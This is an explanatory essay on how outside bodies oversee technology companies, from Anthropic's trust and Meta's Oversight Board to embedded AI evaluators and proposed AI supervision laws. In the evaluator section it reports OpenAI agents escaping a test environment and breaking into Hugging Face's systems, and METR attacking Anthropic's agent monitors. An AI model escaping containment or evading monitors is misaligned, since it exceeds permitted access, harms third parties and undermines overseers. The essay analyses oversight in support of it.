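The trustees are not known to have used their power against management. Their publicly known decisions are board appointments, which the company has welcomed. In May 2025 they appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, whom Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, called an ideal addition to the board, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). They appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026.

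The best candidate for a costly safety decision is Anthropic's handling of Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems. In April 2026 the company restricted it to selected partners. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that the agreement between the trust and the founders had helped them delay its release. He also said that Anthropic believed it was ahead of its rivals at the time. Because the founders wanted the delay too, the episode shows that the company would give up some revenue for safety, but not that the trustees could have forced it to.

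Supporters of the structure can point to another example of restraint. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the prospectus on Anthropic's choice to use its computing power for research and safety rather than to develop image and video generators. Gadinis also explained the value of the legal form in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Twitter's directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's high offer, even if they had thought him the wrong owner, because they owed shareholders the best price. Directors of a public benefit corporation may consider more than the price, and Anthropic's trustees could also replace directors who cared only about money.

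Critics doubt that any of this will hold once safety becomes expensive. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and argues that all three settle conflicts in favour of financial interest, whatever their legal structure. Anthropic's delay of Mythos is a counterexample, unless the company expected the delay to improve its reputation. Reuters Breakingviews makes a narrower criticism that is harder to answer. Its *Η Anthropic μπορεί να βοηθήσει καλύτερα την ανθρωπότητα* (2026) considers the founders sincere but observes that they largely decide for themselves what is good for humanity. As long as a board agrees with the founders, outsiders cannot tell what it would do if they were wrong.

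### Board oversight at 12 companies

Other AI companies mostly promise less. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks, against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90% on oversight by a board committee, because their boards can reverse or make the final decision. Anthropic scored 25% because its board approved changes to the policy and received reports on what models could do, but had no designated risk committee. The other nine companies scored 10% or less.

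The companies rank differently on oversight by a body outside the board. Anthropic scored 75% for its trust, Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning unspecified governance bodies, and the other ten companies scored zero. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic its score because it consults the trust on policy changes and sends it safety reports before releasing a model. Consultation gives the trust much less power than a right to stop the release would.

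The scores measure what companies have written down, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. They compare formal power. OpenAI's 2023 nonprofit board would have scored well, since its directors could dismiss the chief executive at any time.

### How much control management has

A better forecast also has to consider how the founder can secure deference. Here "founder" means management, including the co-founders who still run each company. The table rates management's ability to secure deference from each body, and a high rating means deference is more likely. The ratings are judgements based on the written rules and the events above.

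| Means of control | OpenAI's Foundation board and safety committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing members | Medium: directors choose their successors, and Altman is one of the directors | Low: trustees elect their successors, though the company's board chose the first five |
| Removing members | Low: Altman cannot remove a director by himself | Medium: all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can dissolve the trust |
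| Agenda | Medium: the committee can halt a release, but management decides what to build and when to launch it | High: trustees vote on directors and can only advise on other matters |
| Money and information | High: the Foundation's wealth is mostly company stock, and the committee relies on the company's reports | Medium: trustees have no financial stake, but they also rely on the company's reports |
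| Punishing dissent | Medium: three of the four directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats | Low: trustees have little to lose, though the company can offer them jobs |

OpenAI's committee has the more usable power, because it can block a single release without replacing anybody. Anthropic's trustees can only force a change of directors, which is so drastic that they may be reluctant to do it over one model. That power could still work as a threat, like the European Parliament's right to reject a whole Commission. The trustees do have less financial stake in their company's decisions. If halting a launch lowered OpenAI's value, the Foundation's endowment would shrink too, whereas the trustees would lose no money from a similar fall in Anthropic's value.

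Neither set of rules prevents employees from threatening to resign en masse, which is how OpenAI's board was defeated in 2023. Staff at both companies could find work at a rival within days. Anthropic's listing may have made this pressure stronger. NPR estimates that its 5,300 employees hold $232 billion in shares, and non-founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading. If the directors chosen by the trustees ever delay an important model, employees will be able to see from the share price that same day how much the decision has cost them.

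## Review boards without control of the company: Meta, Google and Axon

Unlike OpenAI's directors and Anthropic's trustees, the members of Meta's Oversight Board, Google's AI ethics council and the ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, never had the power to change who runs the company. Meta's board can give Meta binding orders about individual posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Members of the other two could only give advice, and resign if the company ignored it.

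### How Meta's board works

Facebook, now Meta, announced its Oversight Board in 2018, after a scandal over users' data and criticism of its handling of hate speech in Myanmar. The board chose its first cases in October 2020. It has 21 members from around the world, who can each serve up to three terms of three years.

Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), Meta appoints the trustees, who hold the board's money and formally appoint its members. Meta helped recruit the first members, but members now choose new candidates by majority vote, and the trustees accept or reject them. The trustees can remove members only for breaking the code of conduct, not for their decisions about content.

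Meta cannot take back money it has paid into the trust, but it decides whether to pay in more. It committed $130 million in 2019 and $150 million in 2022, according to BusinessWorld's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*. Members can therefore rule against Meta without fearing for this year's budget, though they may have to worry about the budget in three years. Outside shareholders could not make Meta pay, because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the votes through a special class of shares.

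Users can appeal to the board once they have exhausted Meta's own appeals process, and Meta can refer cases itself. Board members choose which cases to take. A panel of five normally decides each case, and the whole board reviews the draft decision. Meta must carry out the ruling within seven days unless that would break the law. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but it has to act on them only if it decides it has the technical capacity.

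Members of Meta's Oversight Board can add policy recommendations to a ruling. Meta must respond to these publicly within 60 days but can reject them. It can also refuse members' requests for information, for example if it thinks they do not reasonably need the information.

Meta can amend the part of the bylaws that contains its commitments to its Oversight Board if the trustees consent. But to take away an authority it has already granted the board, Meta needs the agreement of two-thirds of the board's members. On paper, this rule protects the board better than Hungary's constitution protected its Constitutional Court.

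### How often the board overturns Meta

In 2021, its first full year of rulings, the Oversight Board overturned Meta in 14 of 20 decisions. Later totals are harder to interpret because they include summary decisions, in which Meta has already reversed itself after the board asked about a post. Summary decisions made up 31 of the 65 decisions in 2024, according to the board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025).

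Suppose members overturned Meta in 70% of the other 34 cases, or about 24. Adding the 31 summary decisions would raise the rate to 85%, even though members would be no more willing to overrule the company. Summary decisions also fail the test for independence in practice, because Meta already agrees with the outcome. Neither rate measures how often Meta makes mistakes, since members pick difficult or important cases.

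The Oversight Board's ruling of September 17, 2026, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, does pass the test. A Facebook user had posted a video, apparently made with AI, in which a Scottish councillor seemed to accuse refugees of rape while welcoming them. The councillor and another user reported the video and then appealed, but nobody at Meta looked at it until the board took up the case. Meta then decided the video broke no rules and did not need an AI label. A majority of the board ordered Meta to remove it as hate speech against refugees. A minority thought the video attacked the politician's supposed views and deserved more protection as political speech.

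Obeying cost Meta almost nothing, since the video and the album containing it had drawn little more than 5,000 views. If following a decision costs the company *k* and openly refusing costs it *D* in bad publicity, it should follow when

k < D

For a single post, k is tiny. A policy change can affect billions of posts, so k is much larger, and D is smaller because Meta never promised to accept recommendations.

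Meta's Oversight Board can also review very few posts. In 2024 it received 558,235 appeals and issued one decision for about every 8,600. A post stays as Meta left it unless the board's members choose the case and rule on it.

### What "implemented" means

*From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's review of its first five years, reports that Meta had implemented 75% of the board's more than 300 recommendations. The board's own staff make this count, and they ask Meta for proof. The board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* explains that they sort Meta's progress into seven categories, including one for recommendations that Meta says it has carried out or already follows but has published nothing to demonstrate this.

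The 75% almost certainly includes unfinished work. The board's annual report a few months earlier gave a figure of 74%, which counted recommendations that Meta had implemented, had in progress or said it was already following. Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* describes the 75% more cautiously, as the share for which Meta agreed to at least some changes.

Meta publishes its own labels for its replies. The table counts the 21 replies dated from January to June 5, 2026, in Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*.

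| Meta's reply | Number | Example of what the board wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing in full | 4 | Check that the data used to train hate-speech detection covers emojis |
| Implementing in part | 9 | Show users reliable information about the origin of AI-made content |
| Work Meta already does | 4 | Give fact-checkers a separate queue of similar posts |
| Assessing feasibility | 3 | Explain the penalties for not disclosing AI-made content |
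| No further action | 1 | Write a separate set of rules for AI-made content |

Meta promised to do everything the board wanted in 19% of these 21 replies. Including partial promises and work Meta says it already does raises the share to 81%. Both are fair summaries, so either percentage alone is a poor measure of the board's influence.

A recommendation can also count as implemented without solving the problem behind it. After Brazil's 2022 election, the board asked Meta for a way to measure how well it protects elections. In June 2025 Meta confirmed it had created one. But in October 2026 the board complained that Meta still had no public measures of whether its election work succeeded, as Exame's *Comitê da Meta diz estar preocupado com 'falhas recorrentes'* (2026) reports.

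A recommendation that Meta accepts can affect far more people than a binding ruling. Meta began labelling AI-made content in May 2024 after the board criticised its handling of an altered video of President Joe Biden. Over 29 days that October, users viewed more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook alone. Meta also relaxed its treatment of the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", which had led to more removals than any other word. The daily number of posts that contained the word and drew over 50,000 views then rose by 19.5%. The board's staff compared the months before and after the change, so events in the news may explain part of the increase.

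### Attempts to gain a wider role

From the beginning, the board's members have wanted to influence Meta's rules as well as its decisions on single posts. In May 2021 they reviewed Donald Trump's indefinite suspension from Facebook and Instagram. According to the Oversight Board, they agreed that he had broken the rules by praising the rioters at the US Capitol but objected to the indefinite penalty. They told Meta to reconsider the penalty rather than choosing one themselves, and Meta set a two-year suspension. They also used the case to recommend a policy for crises, which Meta created in 2022.

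The board addresses the broadest questions in *policy advisory opinions*, which only Meta can request. One concerned cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review before Meta removed them. The board made 32 recommendations, and Meta changed how it chose the users and sharply reduced review delays.

Meta can also limit an opinion by how it words the question. It had replaced professional fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, which users write. When it planned to expand the system abroad, it asked the board which countries to leave out, but not whether to expand at all. Members still warned that the notes were not a proper substitute for fact-checking, according to Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its "supreme court"* (2026). In June 2026 Meta agreed to follow part of their advice.

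In a 2026 pilot, Meta let its Oversight Board review decisions to disable whole accounts. The first ruling, on June 4, concerned an account that Meta had permanently disabled for targeting public figures. MLex's *Meta's account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that members called for clearer information and a fair appeals process. But they upheld both the ban and Meta's decision in another account case, as the board's list of news shows. The pilot has widened the range of subjects members can rule on, but they have not yet used it to overturn a decision Meta wanted to keep.

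Members of Meta's Oversight Board need no permission to publish research. In July 2026 they issued a report on AI models from Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. The models refused requests for political criticism of repressive governments more than twice as often as requests for criticism of more democratic ones, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026). This resembles the European Parliament's habit of starting a practice before anyone had granted it the right to do so.

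Meta would have to agree to change the board's legal documents to allow work for those companies. Members began asking for the change in autumn 2025, and Meta had not agreed by spring 2026. Engadget's source pointed out that members have for years received confidential briefings from Meta, which now competes with the companies they would advise.

### The policy changes of January 2025

Zuckerberg announced in January 2025 that Meta would end professional fact-checking in the United States and loosen its rules on hate speech. He did not consult the board, and the announcement took it by surprise, according to *Meta's oversight board blindsided by Mark Zuckerberg's decision* (Hetzner, 2025). The bylaws did not require him to consult it. Meta had sometimes asked the board for advice on large changes, but this had never become a fixed practice that would have been embarrassing to break.

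In April the board ruled on two disputed posts about transgender people and left both up. A majority thought the posts would have been acceptable even under the old rules, according to NZ Herald's *Anti-trans posts pass muster under Meta's new hate-speech rules*. So the rulings did not test whether Meta would obey an order that contradicted its new policy. The board did criticise the policy changes as hasty and made 17 recommendations related to them, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

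Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'* reports that Meta made no commitment to any substantive change. Yet Meta's own list describes its reply on that word as "assessing feasibility", and still showed the matter as in progress a year later. With a label like this, a company can avoid openly refusing for as long as it likes.

### The October 2026 statement

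On October 17, 2026, during a weekend of nationwide demonstrations, Meta's automated systems disabled the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump. In Brazil, Meta had mistakenly deactivated some of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign advertisements before a runoff election. The board criticised both failures on October 20. The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026) reports the board's view that cross-check should have covered the No Kings accounts and would probably have prevented the error.

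This was a public statement, not a ruling on a case, so it did not bind Meta. Meta had already apologised for the No Kings error the day before. That same day, Brazil's highest electoral court gave the company 24 hours to prove that it was treating both candidates equally, according to The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026). The court could fine Meta daily until it complied, while the board could only repeat advice it had given after Brazil's previous presidential election.

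### Money and the board's future

Platformer reported in April 2026 that Meta had told Oversight Board members it might stop funding the board after 2028 (*Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*). Meta had already cut the board's funding that year and signalled further cuts, and it was referring fewer cases. Staff expected more layoffs.

On May 28 the board announced that Meta would provide another $13 million to keep it running through 2028, according to CNA. The board's co-chair, Carozza, wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that Meta also renewed its promises to refer difficult cases and answer recommendations. News reports put the board's earlier allocation at $30 million or $35 million a year. The trust may hold other money for 2028, but at either rate $13 million would last less than six months.

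There is no good evidence that Meta cut the board's budget to punish it for its rulings. The company was looking for savings to pay for AI infrastructure and was replacing human moderators with automated systems. Whatever the motive, a smaller budget limits how many cases members can examine, and cutting it attracts less attention than closing the board would.

### Whether the board has gained power

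Meta has mostly limited the board's power. Members still overrule the company on individual posts, and they can now also review cases involving Threads and some accounts. In 2025 the board's co-chairs also gained a formal say in the board's budget. But each expansion of what the board could review on Meta's platforms needed Meta's agreement, and the company made its largest policy change in years without consulting the members.

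The law journal article *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* calls the board a "made-up body that exists at the whim of its creator". This slightly overstates Meta's short-term control, since Meta cannot reclaim the trust's money or dismiss members for their rulings. But the description is fair in the longer term, because Meta has no obligation to fund the board after 2028.

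The board members' main weakness is that Meta never has to wait for their opinion, whereas governments had to wait for the European Parliament's. Meta can change a policy whenever it chooses and receive the board's criticism three months later. The members would have much more bargaining power if Meta had to wait for their published opinion before a major policy change took effect, even if it were free to ignore that opinion.

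### Google's council

On March 26, 2019, Google announced an eight-member AI ethics council. It was to meet four times that year and advise on matters such as face recognition, but it had no right to stop a product.

One member of Google's council, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days. Another member was Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before its first meeting.

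The employees influenced this outcome much more than the council's members did. Google could easily have replaced Acquisti, and his leaving could not have reversed any decision. Closing the council was also easy because it had no cases, staff or trust fund, and nobody yet relied on it.

### Axon's board

Axon set up its AI ethics board in 2018, and its chief executive, Rick Smith, took the board's advice seriously for some years. In 2019 members recommended against putting face recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being.

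In the spring of 2022 members voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would have used only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. On June 2, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a much larger plan to develop such drones for schools. Members had urged the company not to announce it.

Smith paused the project on June 5, and nine of the twelve members announced their resignations the next day. The resignations therefore cannot have caused the pause, though Smith may have known they were coming. He also faced heavy criticism from outside the company. The nine left despite the pause because they objected to how Axon had treated their advice, as well as to the drones.

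### When resignation works as a veto

A threat by board members to resign works like the European Parliament's threat to reject a whole Commission. The company should drop a project when the trust and sales it would lose from public resignations, weighted by the chance that members will resign, are worth more than the project.

Resignations hurt a company more when well-known members leave together and explain why, because a company can quietly replace one person. The harm also depends on who the company's customers are. Axon sells to police forces, which answer to elected officials and the public, so it could lose contracts over an ethics dispute. Meta's board would have less leverage, since the company has already considered doing without it.

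Advisers with other jobs lose little income by resigning, which makes their threat to resign believable. But they also lose any influence over the company's next product, so a member who cares about that product has a good reason to stay. A resignation also works only once. The company can fill the empty seats with people who are less likely to leave, and public anger fades, so resigning is more a way to delay the company than to stop it permanently.

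Axon's later conduct fits this description. It set up a new advisory group, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, and in 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of small drones for police and military use. In December 2025, after Axon had followed the board's 2019 advice for six years, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Barry Friedman, one of the nine members who had resigned, criticised the test in the press but could no longer vote against it as a board member.

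## Outside evaluators, public supervisors and the design of AI oversight

Meta can deny its Oversight Board information, but it has to obey the board's rulings on individual posts. By contrast, the outside evaluators who began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026 see much of what the companies do but cannot stop any of it. American lawmakers are debating whether public supervisors should have both information and power. The EU already has an expert panel with limited information and limited power.

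### Evaluators inside AI companies

Evaluators test AI models and companies' safety practices and report what they find. For years they mostly worked from outside, testing a model shortly before its release. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tried working inside a company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems the company uses to monitor its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. The attacks exposed several previously unknown weaknesses.

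That summer, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could not question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. At the end of the month executives of six companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed an accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the pledge is voluntary.

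The companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture first, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies also run a joint business group. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that other evaluators had argued against this sort of tie in an open letter.

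METR obtained stronger terms in October. Six of its staff now have desks and computers at Anthropic and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. SecureBio, an evaluator that studies biological risks, has a narrower task and still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

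OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, has a team of six at the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised.

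If any of these evaluators says nothing, the company proceeds as planned. Their main power is to publish, which works only if the company cares about what they publish. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

### Amodei's outline for a law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed on November 30 that Congress make much of this compulsory. He still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, nevertheless summarises his five principles in detail:

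- Companies would have to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies, or private organisations with a government licence, would test models. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Evaluators from the government or from licensed organisations would work inside every leading company.
- A much more capable model could not help to build future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen this period.
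- An agency would set safety requirements for each level of capability and could block models that failed to meet them, even if they posed no imminent danger.

Unlike the other powers to hold a model back, the waiting period would apply to a new model even if officials did nothing. Once it ended, the company could use the model as it liked unless officials extended the wait or blocked the model.

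This outline goes much further than a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October. Under the draft, only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The model would have to pose an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Companies could pay their evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. Amodei may have changed his mind by November, or the draft may have reflected what Anthropic thought Congress would pass.

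Congress has passed neither. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation has largely stalled but could advance once Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act of 2024 created a scientific panel to advise the officials who enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The panel is publicly funded, and the European Commission selects its experts, who must be independent of AI companies.

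Article 90 of the Act lets panel members send the Commission a *qualified alert* if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, have the company restrict or withdraw it. It may also do nothing. Panel members cannot inspect a company themselves, but they can ask the Commission to request information for them. If they send no alert, the model stays on the market, but the Commission can still open an inquiry.

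An alert is therefore a formal request for someone else to act. It could become more than that if the Commission routinely answered every alert publicly and in detail. The Commission might then find the practice hard to stop, as it did with the European Parliament's votes of confidence in the 1980s.

| | Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Supervisors in Amodei's outline | EU scientific panel |
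|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The company | The government, directly or through licences | The European Commission |
| Who pays | Anthropic pays Accenture; some nonprofits may use their own funds | Companies could pay under Anthropic's October draft | The public |
| What they see | Up to roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | About what an employee sees | What the Commission obtains for them |
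| What they can stop | Nothing | An agency could block training, internal use or release | Nothing; the Commission can restrict a model |
| If they stay silent | The company goes ahead | The company goes ahead after any waiting period | The model stays on the market |

### When an evaluator becomes a supervisor

Amodei had cited bank supervision as a model for his embedded evaluators. In October, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) replied in *Who Can Say No?* that bank supervisors have three things his evaluators would lack. Supervisors have funding that the bank cannot withhold, a series of steps, known to everyone in advance, from a question to a warning to an order, and authority to act at the last step, for example by freezing a product. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider an evaluator without these only an auditor, even if it has a desk in the building and the right to publish.

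Their alternative starts with a fund to which all the companies contribute, so that none pays its own supervisor. A concern would go to a named senior person at the company, then to its board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could halt a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
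- letting agents operate outside a closed test environment

A company could agree to all this by contract, without waiting for a law. New York's banks did something similar before the United States had a central bank. Their clearing house examined its members and could expel them.

A supervisor's weaker powers depend on its strongest one. A company will answer a warning if it expects an order to come next, much as a European Commission president replaces a nominee when Parliament might reject the whole Commission. But the supervisor must also be willing to use its strongest power. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years, yet it never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023.

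METR arguably meets one of the three conditions already. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But METR still has no authority to halt anything. As a partial remedy, Charnock and colleagues suggest sending serious concerns to a body with some power, such as OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust. This would also help that body, because its members would no longer have to rely only on the company's own reports.

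*Who Can Say No?* relies on analogies with banking, aviation and other fields, since no AI company has yet accepted such a supervisor. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review the paper recommends. The contract is the weakest part of the proposal because, as the authors admit, a company facing a costly stop could withdraw from it, restructure or move the work to another country.

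### Information and the dismissals at OpenAI

A supervisor with money, a career ladder and authority can still miss a problem. OpenAI's own engineers had full access when they saw some of their agents' unauthorised internet traffic in May 2026, but they understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Supervisors therefore also need information, and getting it takes time and expertise as well as access.

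Outside evaluation also requires employees who are willing to talk. Documents contain only what somebody chose to write down, and an engineer can explain which documents are missing. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote that the companies held a great deal of private information about risks, and that broad confidentiality agreements kept staff from voicing their concerns. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024) quotes their letter.

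At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports both accounts.

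OpenAI says an investigation found that all three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's October 9 statement, which refers to a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' public letter. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed them for raising safety concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to working with them.

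Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and generally keeps such matters private. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher who explains an incident to an evaluator can easily share information that company rules protect.

Whoever is right, the dispute can discourage other employees from speaking openly. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the three said in the letter they feared that communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Balesni later said former colleagues were afraid to speak. If employees don't know which conversations could get them fired, the careful ones will avoid all of them. METR has proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff.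 A written list of what employees may share would also help.

Korbak had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. Apollo's terms, however, allow its team to publish something an OpenAI employee told them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, the team can report that OpenAI declined.

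### Comparing the design choices

Arguments about AI oversight focus most on who selects the overseers, and the history of legislatures and courts partly supports this focus. Mexico's Congress changed when voters replaced its members, and Hungary's government brought its Constitutional Court under control by choosing new judges. But few people can evaluate an advanced AI model, so a government and a company would often choose from the same small group. For evaluators, the risk of removal probably matters more than who selects them. France's constitutional judges had no second term to hope for, whereas a team on a four-month contract has to think about getting the next one.

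A secret ballot protects members from punishment, but it also keeps the public from knowing who made a bad decision. It hides little in a panel of five, because a unanimous vote reveals everyone's position. Publishing the result and the reasons without the names is a reasonable compromise. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly want the supervisor to withhold the names of employees who challenged a decision and to publish the name of anyone who overrode a warning.

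The voting threshold matters most when members are absent or undecided, because not voting can count as a vote against, as it did in Kamentsev's first defeat. Requiring a majority of all members for approval therefore makes a panel stricter, while requiring the same majority to order a stop makes it more lenient.

A trust like the one that funds Meta's Oversight Board protects a budget for only a few years. A compulsory levy on all large AI companies would be safer than a trust or a fee, because no single company could end it after an unwelcome finding.

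Reviewers also need the power to choose what they examine, which France's Constitutional Council lacked and Meta's board has only in part. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments as an option for evaluators. They also recommend detailed public reports at least every three months, with the evaluator keeping editorial control and stating whether any removed material affects the conclusions.

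The right to publish is the easiest of these powers to obtain, as METR found, and a company can tolerate publication for a long time, as Meta has. The right has more effect when the company must also respond with a decision by a fixed date.

The evidence is strongest for the default rule, because the European Parliament gained influence over laws once the isoglucose judgment made the Council wait for Parliament's opinion before adopting them.

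### One panel under two default rules

Suppose a law creates a panel of five experts to review a new AI model, and any decision takes three votes. In version A of the law, the company can release the model after 30 days unless three members vote to stop it. In version B, the company cannot release the model until three members vote to approve it.

On day 30 two members are satisfied, two are worried and one is still reading the test results. The company releases the model in version A, because only two members would stop it, but holds it back in version B, because only two would approve it.

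Now suppose that each member independently has a 40% chance of being satisfied by day 30, a 40% chance of being worried and a 20% chance of being undecided. The chance that at least three of the five are worried is

10(0.4³)(0.6²) + 5(0.4⁴)(0.6) + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32

The panel therefore stops 32% of releases in version A, and the other 68% go ahead. In version B, only 32% go ahead on day 30, because that is the chance that at least three experts are satisfied. The same experts with the same opinions let through more than twice as many models that day in version A.

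An empty seat makes the difference larger, because with four members and the same three-vote rule, the chance of reaching three votes falls to 18%. A company under version A gains from a vacancy, since the panel is less likely to stop it. Under version B, it wants the seat filled quickly, preferably by someone sympathetic to the company.

The two versions also give the company different reasons to share information. In version A it can hand over an awkward document on day 28 and wait for the deadline to pass, whereas in version B every late document delays the company's release. If the company loses 5 units for each week of waiting and the panel needs two more weeks, the company should accept any extra safety measure that costs it less than 10 units to avoid the wait. In version A the panel members lose this bargaining power as day 30 approaches.

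American proposals have come close to both versions. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to models for up to 30 days before a wider release. *Free to Build* (aicentral, 2026) points out that participation is voluntary and that companies still decide when to release. The order is therefore weaker than version A, because officials cannot stop a release even if they are all worried. A 2025 Senate bill resembles version B. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would have required developers of the most powerful models to submit them for government testing before putting them on the market.

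Under Version B, a slow or hostile panel could hold up a safe model indefinitely. A deadline with an appeal would limit this. For example, if the members had not voted after 60 days, the company could ask a court to decide. The court would have to look at the reasons for the delay, so members who needed more time for a real test could still get it.

### Where the comparison with legislatures fails

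An AI company can move its work to another country, and its staff and investors can leave for a rival, as OpenAI's directors discovered in 2023. The French king had no such option when the Parlement of Paris refused his taxes. Because they can leave, any oversight body that covers only one company is weaker. A public supervisor with authority over all of a country's leading AI companies would be stronger, because employees who left for a domestic rival would find the same rules there. Those companies would still face foreign competition. Hot Air notes that Amodei's law would bind only American companies, and that a Chinese model released in November came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index.

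Speed is another difference. The European Parliament took ten years to turn its unrequested vote on a new Commission into a binding one. A company that released a major model every six months would release 20 in that time. Reviewers who planned to gain power by slowly turning habits into rights could find that the company had already made the important decisions.

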